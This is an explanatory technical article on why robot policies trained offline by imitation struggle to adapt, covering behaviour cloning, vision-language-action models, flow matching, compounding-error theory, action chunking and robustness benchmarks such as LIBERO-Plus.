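# Offline imitation and online learning for robots: why a policy trained once struggles to keep adapting

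## What offline imitation and online learning mean for a robot

In imitation learning, people perform a task, usually by steering the robot's arms remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The learning is offline when the network trains on a fixed set of recordings, with no further contact with the robot or the people. In online learning, the robot repeatedly runs the current version of the network, which then trains on the new data from each run. Most large robot models of the mid-2020s learned by offline imitation and went into use without online learning.

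*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory job in which a robot from the company Physical Intelligence folds a flattened cardboard sheet into a box, sticks a label on it and stacks it in a crate, all within 600 seconds. The robot has two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. The *observation* at any moment consists of the camera images, the joint and gripper positions and the written instruction. The *action* is the next set of target positions for the joints and grippers, which is fourteen numbers. The arms receive a new action 50 times a second.

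The *policy* is the function, here a large neural network, that maps an observation to an action. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, from flat sheet to success, failure or timeout. The *horizon* is the length of the rollout in steps, and a box that takes the full ten minutes has a horizon of 30,000 actions. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the same job by controlling the robot, stored as observations paired with the actions the person chose.

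### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning treats demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, much like labelling photographs. Engineers cut the recordings into N pairs, each an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the person took, and adjust the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

where π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the person did, one moment at a time. If the policy outputs a single best guess with a fixed spread around it, the formula comes down to the squared distance between the guess and the recorded action.

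The loss doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the box. A two-millimetre error adds the same amount to the loss when the gripper is crossing empty air as when it is reaching for the edge of a flap. The loss is also averaged over observations that a person's actions produced. Once the robot works alone, its own actions determine what the cameras show next, and nothing in the training keeps those images close to the recorded ones. This difference is called distribution shift, and small errors can compound as each one carries the robot further from familiar situations.

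In 1988, Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera and laser images. It learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, but Pomerleau already warned that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as driving accurately. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained the network while a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. It then steered alone at up to 20 miles per hour. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more showing the van out of position, and changed the steering direction to match.

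The 1988 network also had trouble at forks in the road, where it could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering then tended to oscillate. This still matters for robot design because human demonstrations contain many similar choices. For example, two people fold the same box in different ways.

### How a vision-language-action model produces movement

Current policies still learn to match recorded actions, but they start from a network that is already trained, such as a vision-language model, which learns from images and text on the web and can answer questions about a photograph. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, turned such models into robot policies and introduced the name vision-language-action model, or VLA.

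They wrote each action as text, using eight integers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. They divided the range of each of the seven continuous quantities into 256 equal bins and gave every bin its own token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Predicting the next token then meant predicting one number in the next action, so the ordinary training loss of a language model served as the behaviour cloning loss. The robot demonstrations came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months, and the team kept web data in the training mix because policies generalised better that way. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and produced only one to three actions a second.

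A robot that needs 50 actions a second needs a different output stage, or *action head*. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, as its backbone and adds an "action expert" with 300 million parameters of its own. The action expert uses the backbone's internal features of the images and the instruction. It outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens, and it predicts 50 consecutive actions together as an *action chunk*, which covers one second of motion at the robot's full rate.

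The action expert generates the chunk by flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method behind many image generators. During training, the procedure takes a recorded chunk A and random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

As τ rises from 0 to 1 the blend moves in a straight line from pure noise to the recorded motion, and its velocity along that line is A − ε. The network receives the blend, the value of τ and the observation o, and learns to predict the velocity v by minimising

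‖v(A(τ), τ, o; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

(Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their own rule for generating actions.) To generate actions, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted velocity. With three camera images, the whole computation took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

A flow-matching policy can turn different draws of noise into different motions, so it can learn a task that people do in more than one way. Suppose half the demonstrators fold the left flap first and half fold the right flap first. A network that outputs one guess under squared error will aim between the flaps, but a flow-matching policy can produce either sequence. *ACG* (2025), a paper on making such policies move more coherently, lists the ability to capture varied human behaviour as a strength of both flow matching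 and diffusion. In a diffusion head, the network learns to remove noise from a corrupted chunk of actions and repeats the removal over several steps.

The network in *CogACT2* (2026) generates 30 actions at a time and predicts the clean chunk instead of the velocity. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. They rate simple regression heads, which output a whole chunk in one pass, as the fastest and as well suited to fine-tuning on a narrow task.

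A robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk before it takes new images. Black and colleagues' faster robots executed 25 of the 50 actions, half a second's worth, and then computed a new chunk. In an experiment in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the robot predicted ten actions at a time and executed five. With 25 actions per chunk, a full-length attempt at the box would take 1,200 decisions instead of 30,000, so errors would have fewer chances to build up. But the robot takes no new images during those 25 actions, so if a flap springs back after the third, it still carries out the other 22.

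Training usually has two stages. Black and colleagues first trained their model on public datasets and about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, which covered 68 tasks and seven robot configurations. They then fine-tuned it for individual jobs on curated demonstrations, using 5 hours for the simplest job and 100 or more for the hardest. Both stages are behaviour cloning. The flow-matching loss replaces the log-probability in the formula above because the log-probability is hard to compute for this kind of model.

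The main change in the current generation of vision-language-action models (VLAs) is broader training data. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 adds 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, and Qwen-VLA adds 7.2 million simulated trajectories. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 also trains on failed attempts and robots' own rollouts, with each episode labeled for quality. According to Kadam and Parsa, supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is still the default way to adapt a VLA.

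### Reward, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to show the robot the right action. The robot tries something and receives a number, called the *reward*, that grades the result. For the box, Amin and colleagues use a rule that suits almost any task. Each step before the last earns −1, and the last step earns 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A person only labels each rollout as a success or failure, and the number of steps determines the rest of the reward. Feedback this rare is called a *sparse reward*.

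The *return* from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r(final)

The *value function* V(o) is the return that the policy can expect on average from observation o onwards. Under this reward, and leaving failures aside, it is simply minus the number of steps still to go. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things turn out after it than the policy's average from the same situation. Measured over n steps, it is

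Adv(oₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ)] − V(oₜ)

where E denotes an average over the possible outcomes.

Suppose each step lasts one second and the policy needs another 100 seconds on average to finish from a half-folded box, so V = −100. The robot presses a flap down in a new way. Ten seconds later, the flap is holding and the average time remaining is 80 seconds. The advantage is −10 + (−80) − (−100) = +10, which means the move saved ten seconds. On another attempt, the flap springs open after ten seconds and leaves 115 seconds of work, so the advantage is −10 + (−115) − (−100) = −25. These numbers rank the attempts without anyone having shown the robot how to press a flap, and a training rule can use them to make the first movement more likely and the second less likely.

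The ranking is only as accurate as the value function, which is a learned estimate. The value function also goes out of date as the policy changes. Once the policy takes 90 seconds on average to finish from the half-folded position, the movement that scored +10 scores 0.

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the average return over rollouts of the policy itself. This is its biggest difference from behaviour cloning, which averages over situations that a person's actions created. The reinforcement learning objective therefore includes the mistakes that the policy produces on its own, such as crushed corners and half-stuck labels.

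Methods differ in which data they can use towards that goal. An *on-policy* method learns only from rollouts of the current policy, so every update makes the earlier rollouts obsolete. An *off-policy* method can also learn from data produced by older policies or people. A robot that spends its full ten minutes on each box makes only six attempts an hour, so discarding attempts wastes scarce data. Amin and colleagues keep all demonstrations, human corrections, and rollouts from both the latest policy and its predecessors.

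### Four distinctions inside "offline" and "online"

Researchers use "offline" and "online" for several differences that need not occur together. One is whether the data come from people's behaviour or the policy's own. If they come only from people, the dataset may contain few of the difficult situations that the policy gets into by itself.

A model that trains once on a fixed dataset is learning offline, even if policies generated the data, as they did for the robot rollouts in π0.7's training set. Without further data collection, the dataset cannot include the mistakes the model makes later.

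Feedback can be either an action to copy or an outcome. An action to copy specifies what the robot should do in that exact situation, but a competent person has to provide it. An outcome is easier to collect and lets a policy become faster than its teachers, but it doesn't show which of 30,000 actions was responsible.

Finally, the network's weights may or may not change. A robot can alter its behaviour during a task because the model has received new input, even if the weights stay the same.

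Pomerleau's later driving network learned from a person at the wheel. Its weights changed about every six seconds as new images arrived, which many engineers would call online learning. However, a person steered throughout, so the network never trained on situations that its own driving had produced. Under the stricter definition of online learning, which requires new data from running the current policy, this was imitation from a live stream. The table sorts some other awkward cases by the same four distinctions.

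| Case | Whose behaviour supplies the data | Does collection continue? | Feedback | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | People, earlier policies or both | No | Outcomes | Yes, during training only |
| Imitation with live corrections | The current policy, with a person taking over at times | Yes | Actions to copy | Yes |
| Repeated "offline" training on the robot's own rollouts | The current and earlier policies, often with demonstrations | Yes, in batches | Mainly outcomes | Yes, between batches |
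| In-context adaptation | The current policy or a person, during use | Yes | Either | No |

The terms "offline" and "online" are most confusing when a robot learns from repeated batches. Amin and colleagues describe their method, RECAP, as iterated "offline" updates because they collect a batch of data, retrain the model and repeat, instead of updating the network while the robot works. Although each retraining is offline, the loop as a whole is online learning, because the second batch comes from the policy trained on the first and so contains that policy's mistakes.

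In-context adaptation can change a robot's behaviour within one task, but whatever the robot has picked up is in the model's input or in a stored memory. Erasing that information restores the original behaviour.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Many comparisons between these methods use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a Franka robot arm, grouped into suites that test spatial layout, objects, goals and long tasks. Recent VLAs succeed in 97 to 99 per cent of its rollouts. But Kadam and Parsa report that π0 and the open model OpenVLA, which both scored above 90 per cent on the standard tasks, scored zero when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can cope with change.

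## How small imitation errors grow over a long task

Behaviour cloning keeps a policy's error small at each step on observations from the demonstrator. The robot then has to carry out hundreds or thousands of consecutive steps on its own. Since 2010, theorists have studied how a small error per step affects performance over a whole rollout. Their results range from no penalty for longer tasks to exponential growth in error, depending on the assumptions about the task and the actions.

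### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the performance lost to imitation errors, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) briefly restates the core of the argument.

A task lasts T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (as good as the expert) and 1. A *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let e be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert reaches.

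Before its first slip, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and the rate e still applies. The probability that the first slip comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), which is t − 1 correct steps followed by a wrong one. After that, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and a low training error puts no limit on what it does there. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs T − t + 1 including the slip itself. Adding up over all the possible times of the first slip gives

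expected cost = Σₜ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ eT²

The inequality is loose because it counts every mistake as if it spoiled the whole task. A mistake halfway through can spoil only the second half, so for small eT the sum is closer to eT²/2.

With e = 0.001 and T = 500, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the policy never recovers from a slip, it takes about 107 wrong steps per rollout on average. Most rollouts have no slips, but those that do average about 271 wrong steps, more than half the task. If the policy always recovers within 10 steps, the average across all rollouts falls to about 5. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths at the same error rate.

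| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one slip | Expected wrong steps, no repair | Expected wrong steps, repair within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 500 | 39% | 107 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4,008 | 50 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 steps makes the damage about three and a half times as large if the policy can't repair its slips, but only doubles it if the policy can. Training on clean demonstrations doesn't guarantee this ability, because the policy has to act well in the states just after a slip, and the expert may never have visited them. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early way to create such states. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner itself has reached. When slips are repairable, DAgger's guaranteed bound on the damage grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps.

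The no-repair case is pessimistic, as the box-folding job shows. If the robot slipped once per thousand actions and never recovered, a full-length attempt of 30,000 actions would almost certainly go wrong early and stay wrong for about 29,000 actions. Amin and colleagues' robot does fold boxes, so either it slips much less often or it recovers from many of its slips.

Grouping actions into chunks reduces accumulated errors less than the smaller number of decisions suggests. If a chunk of 25 actions is 25 times as likely to contain an error as a single action, the robot gains nothing by making fewer decisions, and any advantage of chunking has to come from something else.

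### When no algorithm can avoid it

An upper bound alone doesn't show whether the loss really grows quadratically or whether the quadratic term is an artefact of the proof. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error rate e does lose on the order of eT², but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example therefore shows that a policy with that error rate can do badly, but not that training has to produce such a policy.

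Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well the best possible algorithm could do with N demonstrations. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the expert's choice in a state may also depend on the time step. With a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning loses at most about |S|T²/N compared with the expert, because the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration visited at that time step is at most about |S|/N, which replaces e in the bound above. Doubling the task's length then requires four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same.

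They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, apart from constant factors. A task could be this hard if each step presented one of many rare situations, and any action except the expert's left the robot stuck for the rest of the rollout. Any N demonstrations would miss some of these situations. When one of the missing situations came up, the policy could only guess, and a wrong guess early on would make the robot fail for nearly the whole task.

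The same limit holds even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do at each state it visits. The expert can only label states that come up during those episodes, so the rare ones still go unlabelled. In the worst case, DAgger and similar methods therefore can't beat plain behaviour cloning. But this worst case depends on mistakes that nobody can undo, so it gives little reason to doubt that corrections help with mistakes the robot can undo, such as nudging a box two centimetres to the left.

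Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues gave the learner exact transition probabilities, the equivalent of a perfect simulator, and designed an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for this setting. It copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions so that the distribution of states it visits resembles the expert's. One bound on its error grows with T^1.5 instead of T², and these differ by a factor of about 22 at 500 steps. Another bound grows only linearly in T but shrinks more slowly as the number of demonstrations increases.

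None of these formulas gives a usable number for a robot with cameras. The robot almost never receives the same three images twice, so |S| is enormous and |S|T²/N exceeds any possible loss. A useful theory has to allow the policy to generalise from one observation to another.

### Counting whole demonstrations instead of steps

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) let the policy come from any class of functions, including neural networks, and concluded that the horizon penalty can disappear. They analysed behaviour cloning with its usual log-probability loss, or *log loss*. The sum of this loss over a demonstration measures how probable the policy makes the entire sequence of choices.

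A simple case shows how a bound on imitation error can be independent of task length. Suppose the expert is one of a million candidate policies, all deterministic, and training selects any candidate that agrees with every action in 1,000 demonstrations. Call a candidate bad if it would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 2 per cent of rollouts. The probability that a bad candidate agrees with all 1,000 demonstrations is less than 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even if nearly all the million candidates are bad, the chance that any of them does so is below 0.2 per cent. The selected policy therefore almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in at least 98 per cent of rollouts. This bound is the same whether a demonstration has 50 steps or 5,000.

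For a deterministic expert, the general result has the form

expected loss ≲ R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest total reward that a rollout can earn. If the only reward is 1 for success, R = 1 and the horizon has no effect. If every step earns up to 1, R = T and the loss grows linearly. When the expert varies its choices at random, the loss can shrink more slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

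This is compatible with the quadratic bound because the earlier calculation held e fixed while T grew. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer demonstrations also contain more labelled actions, so with the same number of demonstrations, e can fall in proportion to 1/T, and eT² then grows only as T. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound still holds because their expert may behave differently at every time step. The learner needs a separate table of actions for each step, so log|Π| grows with T. It doesn't grow with T for a neural network that uses the same weights throughout the task.

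Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, online imitation can't improve on offline imitation with the log loss, even in quite benign environments. Interaction can help, however, if the learner can steer into states where the expert's choices are especially informative, or if the expert reports how bad a mistake is as well as the right action. In tests on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on an Atari game, longer episodes did not make behaviour cloning systematically worse.

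The result depends heavily on *realizability*, the assumption that some policy in the class behaves exactly like the expert. In the example above, if the expert isn't among the million candidates, there may be no candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations, in which case the argument fails. Realizability can easily fail for robots, because several people with different habits record the demonstrations, and an operator may remember or notice things that the robot's cameras don't capture. Some error then remains however many demonstrations the team collects, and interaction may still have an advantage.

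### Why continuous movements can be much worse

The arguments so far treat an action as either right or wrong. That works for a chess move or a word, but a robot arm's target position is a real number, and a trained network will almost never output exactly the number the expert chose. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this can make the earlier results useless. They consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that its estimate is not exactly right is still 1. If e counts every inexact action as a slip, then e = 1 and the quadratic bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

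It seems natural to ignore tiny errors and count only large ones. Whether that is safe depends on what the physical system does with a tiny error. Simchowitz and colleagues start from a favourable case, called exponential stability, in which disturbances fade. If two copies of the system start in different states x₁ and x₁′ and receive different actions u and u′, then the distance between them satisfies

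‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁′‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖

with ρ below 1 and the sum running over steps 1 to t. With ρ = 0.9, the limit on the effect of a single bump falls to about 12 per cent of its initial value after 20 steps. The authors require this both when the system runs with no feedback from a policy and when the expert controls it.

Even so, they constructed tasks in which a policy's error during execution is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. The theorem covers what they call *simple* policies. The output of a simple policy changes smoothly with the state and depends only on the current state, and any randomness has the same distribution everywhere. A network that outputs one best guess with a fixed spread around it is an example. For these policies the lower bound on execution error is, apart from a constant,

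min{1.05ᵀ · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

εₙ is the scale of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states after n demonstrations. L and M limit how steeply the policy responds to the state and how quickly that steepness changes. An error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step doubles about every 14 steps and grows 1,000-fold in 142 steps, which takes under three seconds for an arm that receives 50 actions a second. The second term caps the guaranteed damage, and this cap is lower for policies that react more sharply.

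The theorem applies however training uses the demonstrations, whether through behaviour cloning, methods that infer a reward from the expert's behaviour without further interaction, or offline reinforcement learning. Even telling the learner the true cost of every state and action doesn't help. But the theorem covers only data from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how well offline reinforcement learning works with worse data, and a dataset of failed attempts could contain the information that expert data lack.

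### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Similarly, someone who watches a vehicle back up in a perfectly straight line can't tell from the steering whether it is towing a trailer, but a correction that straightens a car can make a trailer jackknife.

In one version of the construction, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy adds an action u to x:

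System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u

System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u

Near the target, the expert in both systems applies u = −0.75y, which cancels the y term and keeps x at zero throughout the demonstrations. If x were nonzero, the expert would add −1.5x to the action in system 1 and +0.875x in system 2, but the demonstrations don't show this difference.

A smooth policy that copies the demonstrations must therefore apply about u = −0.75y + ax for small x, where a is a number that the data don't determine. Each step then multiplies a small drift in x by 1.5 + a in system 1 or by a − 0.875 in system 2. The drift dies out only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below −0.5 in system 1 and above −0.125 in system 2. No value of a meets both conditions, and even the best compromise lets drift grow by about 19 per cent per step in either system.

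The systems are stable without control. If the policy does nothing, system 1 returns to rest, because a drift in x changes y and y pushes x back. Copying the expert's −0.75y cancels that push. The imitator could avoid this by leaving the term out, but then it would not reproduce the demonstrated actions. To start the drift, half of the demonstrations begin in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The imitator can't learn the curve exactly from a finite number of demonstrations, and its remaining error there pushes x slightly away from zero.

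The construction works only because the learner doesn't know which system it has. With a correct model of the dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that are stable on the real system. Here it could also identify the system with a short experiment, by pushing x a little and watching which way it moves.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much harsher result for systems that are unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Even though the expert can keep the system stable, execution error over T steps can grow as 2ᵀ times the training error until it reaches a constant level. After 20 steps, a training error of one in a million can become an error of order one. The result requires a state with enough dimensions, roughly in proportion to log T, but it applies to any policy. Memory, randomness and action chunks therefore can't prevent this growth when the learner has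 only the expert's own trajectories, so avoiding it requires different data.

### Ways around the exponential bound

When the system is stable, a policy that isn't simple can escape the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system where the next x is either ρx + u or −ρx + u and the learner doesn't know which. This toy system is unstable, but one dimension is too few for the 2ᵀ result. Take ρ = 1.2. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = +1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. If the first guess is wrong, x grows to 2.4 times its size, and the next action cancels it. A policy with memory can do better by working out the sign from how x responded to its last action, which is a small example of adaptive control.

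Randomness also helps, but only partly. If the policy chooses between the two corrections with equal probability at each step, x is still nonzero after ten steps only once in 1,024 tries, but in that case it has grown more than 6,000-fold. Simchowitz and colleagues analyzed a broader class of smooth random policies and found the same pattern. These policies can avoid the full exponential growth in error, but rare large failures still make the execution error shrink more slowly with extra data than the training error does.

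A diffusion policy can be random in this way because the spread of its outputs can change with the state. These examples suggest that diffusion policies may help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for this as preliminary, and their proofs don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the helpful kind of randomness.

They also simulated the hard stable system and measured drift in the direction where the expert stays at exactly zero. Ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. During its training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while the drift in rollouts rose, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have given a worse policy. Diffusion Policy, a standard diffusion-based method, drifted less, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift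 further. Random actions drifted less than every learned policy. They caused larger errors at the start, but the system's stability stopped those errors from building up. Random actions are useless for the task, but the comparison shows that the damage came from the learned policy's reactions and not from the system.

### How long a chunk has to be

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a robot executes long enough chunks of actions, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations. The constant doesn't grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback, and that the policy and the model of the dynamics implicit in its predictions form a stable pair. That model doesn't have to be accurate.

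While the robot executes a chunk of actions, it doesn't respond to drift, so a stable system has time to shrink the drift before the policy reacts again. Suppose the drift shrinks by 10 per cent per step and the policy's reaction at the start of a chunk can multiply it by at most ten. A chunk of 22 steps reduces the drift to just under a tenth of its size, which is enough to cancel the worst reaction. If the reaction could multiply the drift by a hundred, 44 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy can multiply the drift, and much longer chunks add little.

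The theorem's guarantee depends on how many actions the robot executes before it looks again. It doesn't cover a policy that predicts 50 actions but executes only the first and then replans. Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on a simulated tool-hanging task, using 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert policy and giving the learner the full state instead of camera images. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead made much less difference. Since the learner had complete information and a single consistent teacher, the benefit can't have come only from coping with hidden information or with several styles of demonstration.

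The tool-hanging policy sends target positions to a low-level controller, which drives the arm towards them and damps out disturbances. The policy therefore controls a system that is already stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking failed badly.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Unstable systems need different data. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are sufficiently *spread*, roughly meaning that they fill a region smoothly instead of lying along a thin path. The error then grows only linearly with T. The policies must be smooth and the expert must keep the system stable, but the system may be unstable on its own. In the two-systems example, spread-out data would include demonstrations with x slightly above or below zero, which would show which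 correction is right.

Zhang and colleagues propose an easy way to get such data. While the expert controls the robot, the software adds random noise to each action before executing it, but records the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the recording captures how the expert brings it back. Because the noise enters through the same motors as the policy's future mistakes, it tends to push the system furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. The data therefore includes the most examples of recovery in those directions, and nobody has to identify them.

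The dataset also needs some clean demonstrations, because noise shifts the average path and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can reproduce the shift. For an even mixture of noisy and clean runs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the rollout error is at most about T times the training error if the expert and the dynamics are smooth and the noise isn't too large. On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, one round of noisy collection performed about as well as DAgger and other methods that return to the expert repeatedly, without using any rollouts from the learned policy. When the noise was strong, recording the disturbed actions as labels instead of the intended ones ruined the policy.

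This weakens a common argument for online imitation, because a single offline dataset can contain the necessary recoveries. But the experts in these experiments were trained policies, which immediately give an exact action for any state. A person steering two arms remotely sees the disturbance late and may overcorrect. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. That concern makes sense for a robot pushing a tab into a slot.

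### What carries over to vision-language-action models

The exponential theorems are worst-case results. They show that on some tasks a whole class of policies fails, but they don't imply that a particular robot's error will grow by 5 per cent per step. Foster and colleagues' results on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, suggest that many tasks are far from this worst case.

The main theorem also doesn't cover current VLAs. π0, for example, isn't a simple policy because it uses flow matching and action chunks. In the box-folding example, a controller that tracks the joint targets brings the arm closer to the stable case in which chunking helps. But the controller stabilises only the arm. A cardboard flap or a leaning stack of crates follows its own dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the arm and the objects together are stable.

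RT-2 uses action tokens and log loss, so it looks more like the setting Foster and colleagues study. But rounding to 256 bins can put a recorded movement off by about 0.2 per cent of its range, even if the model predicts every token correctly. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds imply that such errors can also compound exponentially on a bad enough system. π0's flow-matching loss isn't a log loss, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

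None of the theorems models pretraining either. They are stated in terms of the number of demonstrations one expert gives of one task, whereas a VLA has already trained on many tasks, robots and operators. That variety may supply some of the spread that clean demonstrations of a single task lack, or it may miss the one direction in which a new gripper tends to drift. An engineer has to run the policy to find out, because neither the number of hours in the dataset nor a low validation loss is enough to tell.

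The strongest results support a narrower case for online learning than its advocates often make. For unstable systems, clean expert trajectories can be insufficient for any algorithm, so the training data must include more. The added data could be the policy's own mistakes with corrections, but it could also be deliberately disturbed demonstrations collected once, before training. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction adds beyond such a dataset, and Simchowitz and colleagues leave open what reinforcement learning after deployment can fix.

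## What a fixed set of demonstrations leaves out

Even if a policy's errors never compounded, it would still fail at some jobs because a fixed set of demonstrations limits it in other ways. One limit is *coverage*. Demonstrators rarely make serious mistakes, so their recordings contain few failures and recoveries. The recordings also contain few unusual objects and layouts. If no carton slid off the table during recording, the box-folding robot has no example of what to do when one does.

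A policy that copies people tends to copy their speed and precision. If operators take 40 seconds to stick on a label and put it three millimetres off, the robot will do about the same. This limit is the *demonstrator's ceiling*. Conditions also change after training. The rubber on a gripper wears smooth, someone knocks a camera, the supplier switches to glossier cardboard, or a new customer wants the label on the other side.

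### Rare situations and avoided ones

Suppose 10,000 different oddities can occur, each in one rollout out of 100,000 and never two in the same rollout, so that 10 per cent of rollouts contain one. A set of 10,000 demonstrations misses any particular oddity with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so about 9 per cent of the robot's rollouts contain an oddity that no demonstration included. Collecting more demonstrations does solve this problem, but slowly. The share falls to 3.7 per cent with 100,000 demonstrations and is negligible with a million.

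Collecting more demonstrations helps much less with situations that people avoid, such as a half-crushed carton. Someone has to stage those situations or let the robot produce them.

A policy doesn't need a demonstration of every situation if it generalises from similar ones. How well current policies do this is an empirical question.

### The same tasks with one thing changed

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten published models on LIBERO's simulated tasks, changing one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the position of the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of image noise. They turned these changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded in the first set of tests. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning recipe, and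 RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 76.5% |

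The camera results look worse than those a knocked camera would produce, because some tests doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper, so moving the external camera doesn't change its view.

Adding distracting objects hurt the performance of several models only slightly, but moving the target object hurt it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised positions. OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well on one suite of tasks when it was given no instruction. When the team kept a scene the same but asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. Behaviour cloning can easily produce this result if each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one instruction, because the policy can then predict the actions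 from the images and reach a low loss without using the words.

Two changes at once typically lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate more than their separate effects predicted. For example, if each change alone halved the success rate, independent effects would leave a quarter of the original rate, but the actual result would typically be lower. Real workplaces change in several ways at once, so success rates from tests of single changes are probably higher than a robot would achieve there.

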